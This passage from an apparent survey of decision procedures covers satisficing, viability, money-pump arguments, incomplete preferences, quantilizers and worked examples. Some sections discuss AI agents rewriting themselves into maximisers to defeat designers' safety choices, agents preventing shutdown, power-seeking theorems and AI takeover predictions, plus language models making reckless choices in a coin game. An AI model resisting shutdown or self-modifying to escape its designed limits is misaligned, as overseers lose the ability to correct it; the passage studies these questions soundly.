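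A principal can also give the agent a longer horizon, since an agent that expects to continue has more to lose. This works less well if the agent can't plan that far ahead, and an agent with a fixed end date will still have less to lose in its last few decisions.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also asked five language models for their first choice in the coin game. Three were reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and two were not (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

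| Game | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds, unlimited thinking | Gold | Silver |
| 3 rounds, told to answer quickly | Silver | Not reported |
| 10 rounds, unlimited thinking | Silver | Silver |

The reasoning models made the reckless choice only when it was best for the player and they had time to work this out. More thinking made them better at pursuing the objective in the prompt, and so more dangerous to anyone who had to bear the full loss.

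This is weak evidence about how such models behave in general, because Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as an illustration and the models date from 2024 and 2025. A model could also make the correct choice through bad reasoning. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose silver after counting the full $10 loss in the last round, although it had stopped losses at zero in the three-round game.

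### Limits on outcomes and limits on thinking

Simon studied limits on what an agent can compute and know. Viability theory deals with limits on the agent's state, such as its charge, temperature or money. An agent can face either kind without the other. A chess program has limited time to think but no battery to protect, and a trader with a perfect computer can still go bankrupt.

Keeping the state within limits can require a lot of computation. With ten essential quantities, each at one of 100 levels, the deletion procedure has 10²⁰ states to check. The survival bandit agent needs to know the probability of every outcome and to plan backward from the last round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume perfect rationality in their theorems and leave the case of limited computation to later work. Ashby's homeostat does almost no computing, but only because it can tolerate many failures while it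 searches.

Viability still resembles satisficing in two ways. Dividing states into safe and unsafe is the same as giving them Simon's two payoffs, 1 and 0, and a separate limit for each essential quantity works like his separate aspiration levels. Unlike viability, though, satisficing tests one choice at a time. Suppose the robot is five steps from its charger with five units of charge left. If it checks only that it will have some charge after the next step, a step away from the charger would pass, but the robot would then be six steps away with four units left and could never get back.

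Once somebody has worked out the kernel, a satisficer can use it as its test. The robot then only needs to check that each step will leave it with at least as many units of charge as there are steps back to the charger, and it can take the first action that passes. The planning was already done to find that rule. If the robot had to do the planning itself, it would drain the same battery that powers its wheels. Five steps from the charger with six units left, it could use one unit for planning before it had to turn back.

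## Whether an agent that does not maximise stays that way

An agent that can plan may also be able to change its own decision rule, or build another agent that follows a different one. If a designer chose satisficing or quantilization to make the agent safer, either change could defeat that purpose. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it has no reason to make such a change.

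Two arguments suggest that many agents would move towards maximising expected utility. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has also argued that a satisficer can reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser.

### A money pump

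Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a candidate for a university job who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the pay differs by $500, but the higher pay when the difference is $1,000. He therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

He starts with the full professorship. The dean lets him exchange it for the assistant post for $20, exchange that for the associate post for another $20, and then exchange that for the full professorship for a third $20. He has paid $60 to end up with the job he started with, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

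A candidate who knows about all three exchanges can avoid this. He foresees that he would accept the last one, so accepting the second would bring him back to the full professorship with less money. He therefore stops after the first exchange and keeps the assistant post, which he prefers to the job he started with.

Gustafsson therefore gives a version that also works on people who look ahead. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the discussion:

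1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Exchange it for the associate post, free of charge.
3. Exchange it for the assistant post, free of charge.

If the candidate refuses all three, he keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. But he knows he would accept the third offer. Refusing the second would therefore make him an assistant professor, and he would rather be an associate. Refusing the first would then make him an associate professor, and he would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor, so he pays. If small changes in wealth don't affect his preferences, a longer series of offers can make him pay over $1,000,000 at the start.

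This argument assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has already turned down. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. The assumption matters little for cyclic preferences but a great deal for incomplete ones.

### Options the agent can't compare

Simon's job-seeker can't say how much salary would make up for a longer journey. Suppose job A pays €45,000 and is 40 minutes away, while job B pays €42,000 and is 30 minutes away. She ranks one job above another only if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other, so she has no preference between A and B.

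She isn't indifferent between the jobs either. If she were, another €100 a year for job A would make her prefer it, and it doesn't. Philosophers call a lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules out such gaps.

*Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function can represent preferences like these, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, yet pepperoni must have more than mushroom.

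In a simple money pump, the job-seeker exchanges A for B, and then exchanges B for a version of A that pays €100 less. Her preferences allow both exchanges, which together leave her worse off. But her preferences don't require her to accept either one, so nobody could rely on her to lose money this way.

Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which works like this for an employment agency that makes up to four offers. Again, accepting any offer ends the discussion, and refusing them all leaves her with A for free:

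1. Pay €100 and keep A.
2. Pay €200 and keep A.
3. Exchange A for B, free of charge.
4. Pay €100 and exchange A for B.

She might accept the fourth offer, since she has no preference between A alone and B with a €100 fee. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with B and a €100 fee, which is worse than B alone, and could not lead to anything she prefers to B. So she would accept the third offer and get B. This means that at the second offer she would be choosing between A with a €200 fee and B, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with A and a €200 fee, and could not get her anything she prefers to A with a €100 fee, so she accepts it and pays the €100.

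This argument needs more assumptions than the argument against cycles. The agent must follow a principle of precaution, which forbids refusing a sure thing when the alternative might turn out worse and can't turn out better. Gustafsson derives this principle from several others. One is that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, a series of her choices can't be irrational unless at least one of those choices is. Another is that a choice can't become irrational because of what the agent happens to do later. He also assumes that if two options remain unranked when one is made slightly worse, they also remain unranked under some slight worsening of the other. Separability is now essential too, because when the agent considers paying €100 for job B, she must ignore the fact that she has just turned it down when it was free.

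### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, drops separability. He proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down.

With this policy, the job-seeker can safely refuse the agency's first offer, job B with no fee, because she will then never accept the second, which is B for €100. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing.

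Gustafsson would object that the refused offers are sunk costs. But considering sunk costs is a mistake when it leads people to give up something they would now prefer, and Thornley's policy doesn't require that. Thornley proves that an agent can follow the policy without ever acting against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will get, and it can predict its own later choices.

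An agent without foresight loses this guarantee. Suppose someone refuses a job at €50,000, expecting something better, and can then choose only between the same job at €47,000 and unemployment. Both are worse than what she refused, so the policy forbids both. Thornley answers that bad results in such cases come from ignorance and don't show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the idea into a full decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent looks at the plans still open to it and discards any it likes less than another. Among those left, it avoids plans that were worse than an alternative at an earlier stage, and picks any of the rest. The rule extends one that Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*.

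Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. When chance affects the results, an agent that picks the best plan from where it stands has this guarantee only if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the end has the guarantee even when the probability does depend on those plans. A third kind of agent, which chooses a plan at the start and carries it out whatever happens, also avoids sure loss but may have to act against its preferences along the way.

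These rules might close the gaps in an agent's preferences that they were meant to preserve. After refusing A, the job-seeker will always choose B over a version of A that pays €100 less, just as if she preferred B. If this happened often enough, she might end up behaving like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and answers it with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule walks towards the water, its destination is predictable, but it still doesn't prefer water to hay. Petersen also considers agents that discover options they had never considered. If no new options appear, none of the gaps close. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how complete the agent's preferences can become.

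A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves the trammelling to the first step, when the agent picks its plan. How much that matters depends on what the gaps in the agent's preferences are for. Thornley wants to use the gaps to build AI systems that will let people shut them down. If a system starts by picking a plan that avoids shutdown, it doesn't help much that it could equally well have picked another.

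### What the arguments establish

Many AI safety researchers have taken coherence arguments to show that advanced systems will maximise expected utility. Stephen Omohundro argued this in 2007, claiming to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from an agent's need to avoid exploitation. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong says agents that don't maximise are under pressure to become equivalent to ones that do, and treats completeness as trivial. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that preferential gaps lead agents to choose strategies worse than others available to them.

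Thornley replies that no theorem supports the general claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem covers strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent whose preference gaps are harmless.

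Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what an advanced AI system is likely to do. A system could therefore follow Thornley's policy even if Gustafsson were right that no ideally rational agent would need to.

Clifton and DiGiovanni add that avoiding sure loss doesn't settle how an agent should decide. At most, it requires that an observer be able to describe the agent's behaviour as maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities, which may have nothing to do with what the agent believes. The job-seeker could take A on one occasion and B on another. Each choice fits some utility function, but the observer could not have predicted from any single function that she might take either job even if A paid €100 more.

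None of this undermines the argument against preference cycles, since Thornley and Petersen both require preferences without them. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the usual one, namely that a capable agent has reason to get rid of cycles but can keep the gaps in its preferences.

### Can a bounded agent afford consistency?

Gustafsson accepts that nobody could store a ranking of every pair of options. He compares completeness to a calculator, which doesn't store the answer to every sum but can work out any answer when needed. An agent that gives every option a fixed numerical score automatically satisfies completeness and transitivity, but it is hard to find a score that reflects everything the agent values. An agent that compares options pair by pair has no such guarantee. With 1,000 options, there are about 166 million groups of three that might contain a cycle.

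Foresight can be just as demanding, because an agent that faces 30 two-option choices in a row has more than a billion possible sequences to consider. Memory is less of a problem for Thornley's policy if preferences are transitive, because the agent can forget a refused option once it has refused a better one.

In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong says that real agents can't consult their whole history or plan their whole future. He suggests that an agent might record its decisions until the record became too long, then replace it with a utility function that fits them. Shortage of memory could then push it towards maximising. He also points out that an agent is under a lot of pressure to be consistent if it makes trillions of related decisions, but under none if it makes only one.

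Gustafsson thinks an agent's rationality can't depend on luck, so for him it doesn't matter how rarely anyone meets a money pump. But a bounded agent has to consider how likely the loss is. If removing an inconsistency takes €5 worth of effort, and keeping it carries a one in a hundred chance of losing €60, the agent should keep it.

Simon's approach to several goals leaves payoffs only partly ordered, like the job-seeker's preferences. His separate aspiration levels alone don't prevent the two-step pump. If the job-seeker wants at least €40,000 and a journey of at most 45 minutes, then A, B and A with €100 less pay are all satisfactory. But Simon's agent stops looking once it has something satisfactory, so it normally wouldn't consider the exchanges.

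A rule close to Simon's ensures that an agent never ends up worse off than it started. The job-seeker keeps her current job unless a new one is better in some respect and worse in none. She needs neither memory nor foresight, because each exchange she accepts is an improvement. But she will refuse B even if she could later exchange B for A with €1,000 more pay, a gain that Petersen's rule would let her plan for. An agent that can't look that far ahead can still act safely with incomplete preferences if it favours what it already has.

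### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

An agent that never loses money to anyone might still change its rule. The satisficer in Armstrong (2011), *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, has a utility function U and is content once its expected utility reaches a target. Armstrong observes that, in general,

E[U if the agent maximises U] ≥ E[U if the agent satisfices U]

If a satisficer has a strategy that meets its target, becoming a maximiser should meet the target too, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. The strategy might be complicated, whereas an agent that can rewrite its own program might find it easy to become a maximiser.

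The inequality shows that the satisficer may make the change, but not that it prefers to, because its rule treats all options that meet the target alike. Which one it takes depends on the order in which it considers them or on how it breaks ties. Armstrong later concluded that ordinary satisficers could develop in very different directions, with almost nothing to constrain them.

One of Armstrong's readers found a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin and gets 8 if she loses. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one. If her target were 8.5, she would have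 no reason to change, because either rule would meet it.

Sally could also avoid the change by choosing a whole plan in advance, such as "turn down the first prize". Armstrong responds that she would then be acting like a maximiser anyway. That is true here, but if her target were 8.5, both plans would meet it and she could still take the 9.

A different definition of "good enough" also removes the problem. If Sally gets no extra utility from paperclips beyond the ninth, both rules give her 8.5. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

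Armstrong's satisficer uses the average-payoff rule from Simon's 1953 draft. The rule Simon published is stricter because it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. Suppose an agent that wants at least 9 paperclips can have either 20 for certain or a 90 percent chance of a million and a 10 percent chance of none. A maximiser would take the gamble. The average-payoff rule therefore permits the agent to become a maximiser, but the published rule does not, because the agent could end up with none. The published rule rules out only outcomes the agent counts as failures, so it would still permit the agent to become a maximiser that was sure to produce 9 paperclips by some disastrous method.

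### A planner and a quantilizer

The aspiration-based planner of Dima and colleagues treats overshooting its target as a failure, so its rule forbids it from becoming a maximiser. If the shopping robot with a target of 2.5 apples became one, it would average 4 apples and miss the target.

But the robot could toss a weighted coin to decide whether to become a maximiser or a minimiser, and still average 2.5. It could also build a helper that maximised closeness to 2.5. An upper limit therefore rules out a plain maximiser of apples but not every kind of optimiser. The planner chooses only among the actions in its model, so whether it stays a non-maximiser is in question only if those actions include self-modification.

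Unlike the threshold satisficer, a quantilizer may well rank "become a maximiser" highest among its options, but its cap on probabilities limits how often it can choose that option. If the default includes such a change once in a million choices and q = 0.01, the quantilizer makes it at most once in 10,000. The risk builds up because the change may be permanent. If the opportunity arises at every choice, the probability that the quantilizer has changed after 10,000 choices can be as high as 63 percent. To rule this out, a designer would need a default that never includes the change.

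### Retargetable decision rules

An agent may still be a concern even if it remains a satisficer. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that many rules other than maximisation also lead agents to stay alive and keep their options open.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Take the utilities 10, 5 and 0 and assign them to the three outcomes in every possible way. The last column adds a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5:

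| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Death or cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Death or apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Death or cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Death or apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Cherry or apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Cherry or apple |

The maximiser survives in four cases out of six. The satisficer always survives in two cases and survives half the time in the other four, so its overall survival rate is also two thirds. Both tend to survive because two of the three outcomes require survival.

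A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings can redirect it. For example, it is retargetable from death to survival if there is a fixed rearrangement that makes survival more likely whenever the original settings make death more likely. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same arrangement twice, then at least n times as many arrangements favour survival as favour death.

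Maximising is only one way to meet this condition. A rule that picks an outcome at random meets it, and so does one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that a wide class of rules that depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes meet it. A rule that always chooses death doesn't, because no setting can change its choice.

"Power-seeking" here means only moving to states from which the agent could reach many others. Even an agent following the random rule tends to do that without aiming at anything.

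A quantilizer with a fixed default can fall outside the theorem. Suppose that by default it lets people switch it off 98 percent of the time and prevents this 2 percent of the time. With q = 0.1, it prevents shutdown at most 20 percent of the time whatever its utility function, so no rearrangement of the utilities can make it more likely to resist than to comply.

### From the theorem to trained systems

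For systems that learn, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with a key in the first room and a sword further on. If a training method is good enough to reach the sword, it will produce an agent that stays in the first room when the key earns more reward, and one that leaves when the sword does. An older method called DQN never learned to leave the room, so changing the rewards could not redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, but present this as speculation.

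Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts arrangements of settings. It doesn't give the probability that developers will choose a particular one, and developers don't choose rewards at random. It also doesn't show that a trained agent pursues the reward used in training. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes the agent during training without ensuring that it will seek reward elsewhere. They also exclude agents whose aims match people's interests, and say that their results don't prove anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world.

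In his thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. That prediction depends on the system pursuing its formal objective, which the theorem does not establish.

Later critics have questioned how much such reasoning can support. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He finds some bias towards choices that keep more options open, but thinks this only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope compare arguments that count possible goals with a similar argument about learning. Far more functions fit a neural network's training data and fail on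 new data than fit both, so counting would suggest that networks almost never generalise. They often do, because training favours some functions over others.

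## One decision under every procedure

A firm has to choose one of four plans, and its two models of the market, M1 and M2, forecast different profits for each plan. The numbers are invented to make the procedures disagree. Profits are in thousands of euros, the firm values every euro equally, and M1 has a probability of 0.8 in procedures that use probabilities.

| Plan | Profit under M1 | Profit under M2 | Expected profit |
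|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 |
| D | 40 | 55 | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 55 = 43 |

### Choosing by expected profit

A firm that maximises expected utility picks A. It would pick B if M1's probability were between 0.2 and about 0.56, and D if it were below 0.2. C is not best at any probability. A firm that took A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 would average 72 under M1 and 35 under M2, which beats C under both models.

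The choice of A also depends on the utility function. If the firm had no use for profits above 60, A would be worth 0.8 × 60 = 48, C 54 and B still 58, so the firm would pick B.

Now suppose the firm must pay 8 for a study to learn each plan's expected profit. It studies C first and expects the other plans' values to be spread evenly between 0 and 100. C's expected profit of 62 is above 60, the threshold for that cost, so the firm stops and takes C. Another study would raise the best value found by (100 − 62)²/200 = 7.22 on average, which is less than 8, but the firm would continue if studies cost 7. The choice also depends on the order of study. The firm would have taken A if it had started with A, and if it had started with B or D, it would have continued until it reached A or C.

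The firm's beliefs about the other plans matter just as much. If it knew that one of the three was worth 80 and the others less than 62, but not which was which, it should continue. Finding the good plan would take two studies on average, so the firm would pay 16 to gain 18.

With q = 0.5, a quantilizer whose default gives each plan the same probability picks from the top half of the ranking, so it takes A or C with equal chance. This averages 71 overall, but only 15 if M2 is right. With q = 0.25, it always takes A, which raises the overall average to 80 but cuts the average under M2 to zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe this danger, in which adjusting the setting seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

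Changing the default also has a large effect. If the firm's managers would normally choose A 1 percent of the time, B 50 percent, C 9 percent and D 40 percent, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses A 2 percent of the time, B 80 percent and C 18 percent.

With β = 0.05 and a default that gives all four options equal probability, an agent penalized for leaving the default chooses A 53 percent of the time, C 21 percent, B 18 percent and D 8 percent. If a mistake raised A's expected profit from 80 to 200, this agent would choose A 99.8 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 and the same default would still choose A half the time, because A's rank would not change.

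An aspiration-based planner with a target of exactly 60 can toss a fair coin to choose between B and C, since (58 + 62)/2 = 60. It could also take A with a probability of 46 percent and D otherwise, but then its average under M2 would be about 30 instead of 40. If any expected profit from 55 to 65 were acceptable, it could take B or C without tossing a coin. Dima and colleagues suggest extra criteria, including a preference for less variable results, which would favour B because its profit differs by only 10 between the models. With a target of 80, the planner has to take A.

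### Choosing by what happens under each model

Simon's rule requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. At an aspiration level of 50, the firm picks B, because A could earn 0, C could earn 30 and D could earn 40. At 51 no plan passes, and the firm has to lower its level or look for a fifth plan. At 40 both B and D pass, and the firm takes whichever it examines first.

Simon also described such a choice as having several payoffs, one for each possible outcome, and thought it most plausible to give them all the same threshold, which makes the threshold a guaranteed minimum. If the thresholds were instead 70 under M1 and 30 under M2, only C would pass.

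A less strict rule is to compare plans by their probability of earning at least 50, which is 100 percent for B, 80 percent for A and C, and 20 percent for D. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) distinguishes between maximising the probability of success and accepting any plan that meets a threshold. A planner that maximises chooses B, while one with a threshold of 75 percent chooses the first plan it finds among A, B and C. Maximising can require an infinitely long plan if the agent can't fully observe its situation. For example, a robot that can't be sure it has locked a door might go on checking forever because each check makes success slightly more likely.

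Under maxmin, the firm compares the plans' lowest profits, which are 0 for A, 50 for B, 30 for C and 40 for D, and picks B. This assumes that the firm treats every probability of M1 from 0 to 1 as possible. If it were sure the probability was at least 0.6, A's worst expected profit would be 60, B's 56 and C's 54, so it would pick A. Maximality permits all four plans when every probability is possible, because no plan beats another under both models.

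Minimax regret compares each plan with the best one under each model, which earns 100 under M1 and 55 under M2:

| Plan | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 60 |

C has the smallest maximum regret. If A became unavailable, the best profit under M1 would fall to 70. B's maximum regret would then be 10 and C's 25, so the firm would switch to B, even though it would not have chosen A. It would also switch to B if A's profit under M1 were below 85.

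Under Hansen and Sargent's penalty for departing from a reference model, the firm's choice changes as θ falls and the firm becomes more cautious. With a reference probability of 0.8 for M1, the firm picks A at θ = 100, C at θ = 40 and B at θ = 20. At θ = 40, the values are 58.2 for C, 57.8 for B and 53.0 for A.

For robust satisficing, let the horizon h be the probability moved from M1 to M2. Moving 0.1 lowers A's expected profit by 10, B's by 1 and C's by 4, and raises D's by 1.5. The robustness is therefore (80 − target)/100 for A, (58 − target)/10 for B and (62 − target)/40 for C. None can exceed 0.8, because M1 starts with a probability of 0.8.

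| Target | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | B |
| 55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 | B |
| 65 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The choice changes at a target of about 55.6. At a target of 50, D has zero robustness because its expected earnings are below 50 under the firm's best estimate. D would reach the target if at least 0.47 of the probability moved to M2.

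The kind of error matters as well as its size. If the firm trusted the probabilities but thought it might have overestimated every plan's profit by the same amount, each plan's robustness would be its expected profit minus the target. Plan A would then be the most robust at every target below 80.

Finally, suppose the firm needs at least 20 to pay its bills. This rules out A, and C has the highest expected profit of the rest. If the firm needs more than 30, C is also ruled out and the firm takes B. If M1's probability were below two thirds, the firm would choose B over C even if it needed only 20.

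A would still be ruled out even if its profit under M1 rose to a million. A requirement that always takes priority conflicts with the continuity axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says must be dropped if an agent is to prefer one thing infinitely more than another.

Viability theory would set the limit on the firm's savings instead of on its profit in a single year. Suppose the firm needs 20 every year, has 20 saved, and the same model is right every year. It can safely try A, because if A earns nothing, the firm pays its bills from savings, learns that M2 is right, and switches to D, which earns 55.

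### If the decision recurs

The firm could also learn from experience. Suppose it makes this choice every year and M1 is right in four years out of five, but the firm knows only its past profits. Only A can meet a target of 71 in the long run, because 71 is halfway between the average profits of A and C. With a target of 60, the firm may settle on C and never find out that A is better.

Whether settling on C counts as a mistake depends on how one measures regret. Ordinary regret adds 80 − 62 = 18 for each year with C. Shinriki and colleagues describe another measure, S-regret, which counts only the shortfall from the target. C earns more than the target of 60 on average, so the firm has no S-regret. They use ordinary regret because it lets them compare satisficing methods with maximising ones.

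The procedures also differ when no plan can meet the target. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a simple policy that keeps choosing an action whose average is above the target, or chooses at random if there is none. At a target of 90, this policy would average about 61 in the long run. Risk-sensitive satisficing, which uses each plan's accumulated shortfall, would choose A about 53 percent of the time and average about 69.

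### What each procedure needs and guarantees

The last column lists which of four features each procedure keeps from Simon's: setting an aspiration level, searching sequentially, doing without probabilities, and adjusting the aspiration level with experience.

| Procedure | Limit it addresses | What it must be given | What it guarantees | What it still optimises | Simon's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
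| Expected utility maximisation | None | Options, probabilities, utilities | Highest average utility if these are right | Expected utility | None |
| Simon's satisficing | Computation and information | Possible outcomes, aspiration level, search order | Every listed outcome is satisfactory, if an option passes | Nothing | All four |
| Search with a calculated threshold | Computation | Distribution of values, cost of each inspection | Best average result after costs if these are right | Value minus cost | Aspiration level, sequential search |
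| Bounded optimality | Computation | Machine, environments, utility function | Best average result the machine can achieve | Choice of program, made by the designer | None required |
| Auction among hypotheses | Computation | Hypotheses, endless series of decisions | No lasting overestimation; believable promises tested | Highest bid in each round | Adjustment |
| Risk-sensitive satisficing | Unknown rewards | Target, repeated trials | Finite regret if only the best action can meet the target | Accumulated surplus over the target | Aspiration level, no probabilities; adjustment in one version |
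| Aspiration-based planning | Incomplete objective | World model, measured quantities, acceptable totals | Acceptable average totals if attainable and the model is right | Reachable extremes, during preparation | Aspiration level |
| Charge for leaving a default | Computation | Default, utilities, β | Best balance of utility and divergence | Utility minus the charge | Sequential search in one version |
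| Quantilizer | Incomplete objective | Default, ranking, q | Expected harm at most 1/q times the default's | Estimated utility, under a cap | A cut-off that moves with the default |
| Maxmin | Untrusted model | Set of models | Highest worst-case expected utility over the set | Worst case | No single distribution |
| Minimax regret | Untrusted model | Set of models, full list of options | Smallest possible largest regret | Largest regret | No single distribution |
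| Robust satisficing | Untrusted model | Estimate, widening sets, target | Target met for every error up to the option's robustness | Robustness | Aspiration level; probabilities optional |
| Viability | Limits on the agent's state | Limits, model of how the state changes | Staying within the limits from any state in the kernel | Nothing, once it knows the kernel | Aspiration levels; no probabilities in the strict form |
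| Homeostatic rewards | Limits on the agent's state | Set points, measure of deviation | Least discounted deviation if the agent learns well | Total reward | Targets |

### Replacing one maximum with another

Most procedures that give up maximising expected utility still maximise or minimise something else. According to *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, Ben-Haim called his model "robust optimizing" in the 2001 edition of his book on info-gap theory and changed the name to "robust satisficing" in the 2006 edition.

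Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso accept in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2010) that a robust satisficer maximises its confidence of getting a good enough result. Maximising this confidence instead of estimated profit changes the decision in the example, where the firm with a target of 50 takes B instead of A. But the optimiser's curse affects estimates of robustness as well as estimates of profit.

Schwartz and colleagues also claim that robust satisficing is a standard of rational choice, while Simon's satisficing is advice for people who can't reach the usual standard. In their view, someone with unlimited computing power wouldn't need to satisfice as Simon described, but still couldn't maximise expected utility if nobody knew the probabilities. In their example, a student is choosing a college for its field biology. One college has three suitable professors and the other has one, so the first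 would still suit her if a professor left. She can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

This distinction between the two ideas is too sharp. Simon said his models were useful because of limits on an agent's "knowledge and capabilities", and his house seller lacks information about future offers that computation could not supply. The college example also assumes that one departure is an equally serious error at either college. If the three professors work in the same laboratory, they may all leave together. The student can then count them as one, but to do so she needs to know something about what causes departures.

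Robustness is most useful when the top options have nearly equal estimates. Schwartz and colleagues apply it to a student choosing among excellent colleges. They argue that trying to rank the colleges further is a waste of time, but that some would suit the student much better than others if things went wrong. Plans B and C are similarly close, with expected profits of 58 and 62. Moving 0.3 of the probability from M1 to M2 lowers C's expected profit by 12 but B's by only 3.

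### The list of options

Under several procedures, the choice depends on options that the agent doesn't take. Minimax regret switched from C to B when A disappeared. Bad options can also affect the quantilizer. If somebody added four worthless plans and gave all eight equal default probabilities, the top half would consist of A, B, C and D, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose among the original plans at random. The additions wouldn't change the choice under expected utility maximisation, maxmin or Simon's rule at a level of 50, though with Simon's rule the firm might spend longer searching.

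If none of the plans is good, expected utility maximisation, maxmin, minimax regret and quantilization will still select one. Simon's rule, robust satisficing and the viability requirement can fail to select any. In the example, this happened at an aspiration level of 51, a target of 85 and a requirement above 50, respectively. An aspiration-based planner also can't meet a target above 80 or below 43.

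### Stating the goal

Procedures with targets also differ in how much of the result the target describes. For decision transformers, which are models trained to produce actions that lead to a stated total reward, the target is a single number. For active inference agents, it is a probability distribution over what they will observe. Dima and colleagues consider the first too restrictive for many tasks and the second too broad to study easily. They place their own planner's targets, which are sets of acceptable average totals, between the two.

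Two options with the same expected profit can carry different risks. The firm's expected profit is 60 whether it tosses a fair coin between B and C or a weighted coin between A and D, but it risks earning nothing only with the weighted coin. It could add a limit of 5 percent on the probability of earning less than 20. This would rule out the weighted coin, which selects A 46 percent of the time and so gives a 9 percent chance of earning nothing, since M2 is right one time in five.
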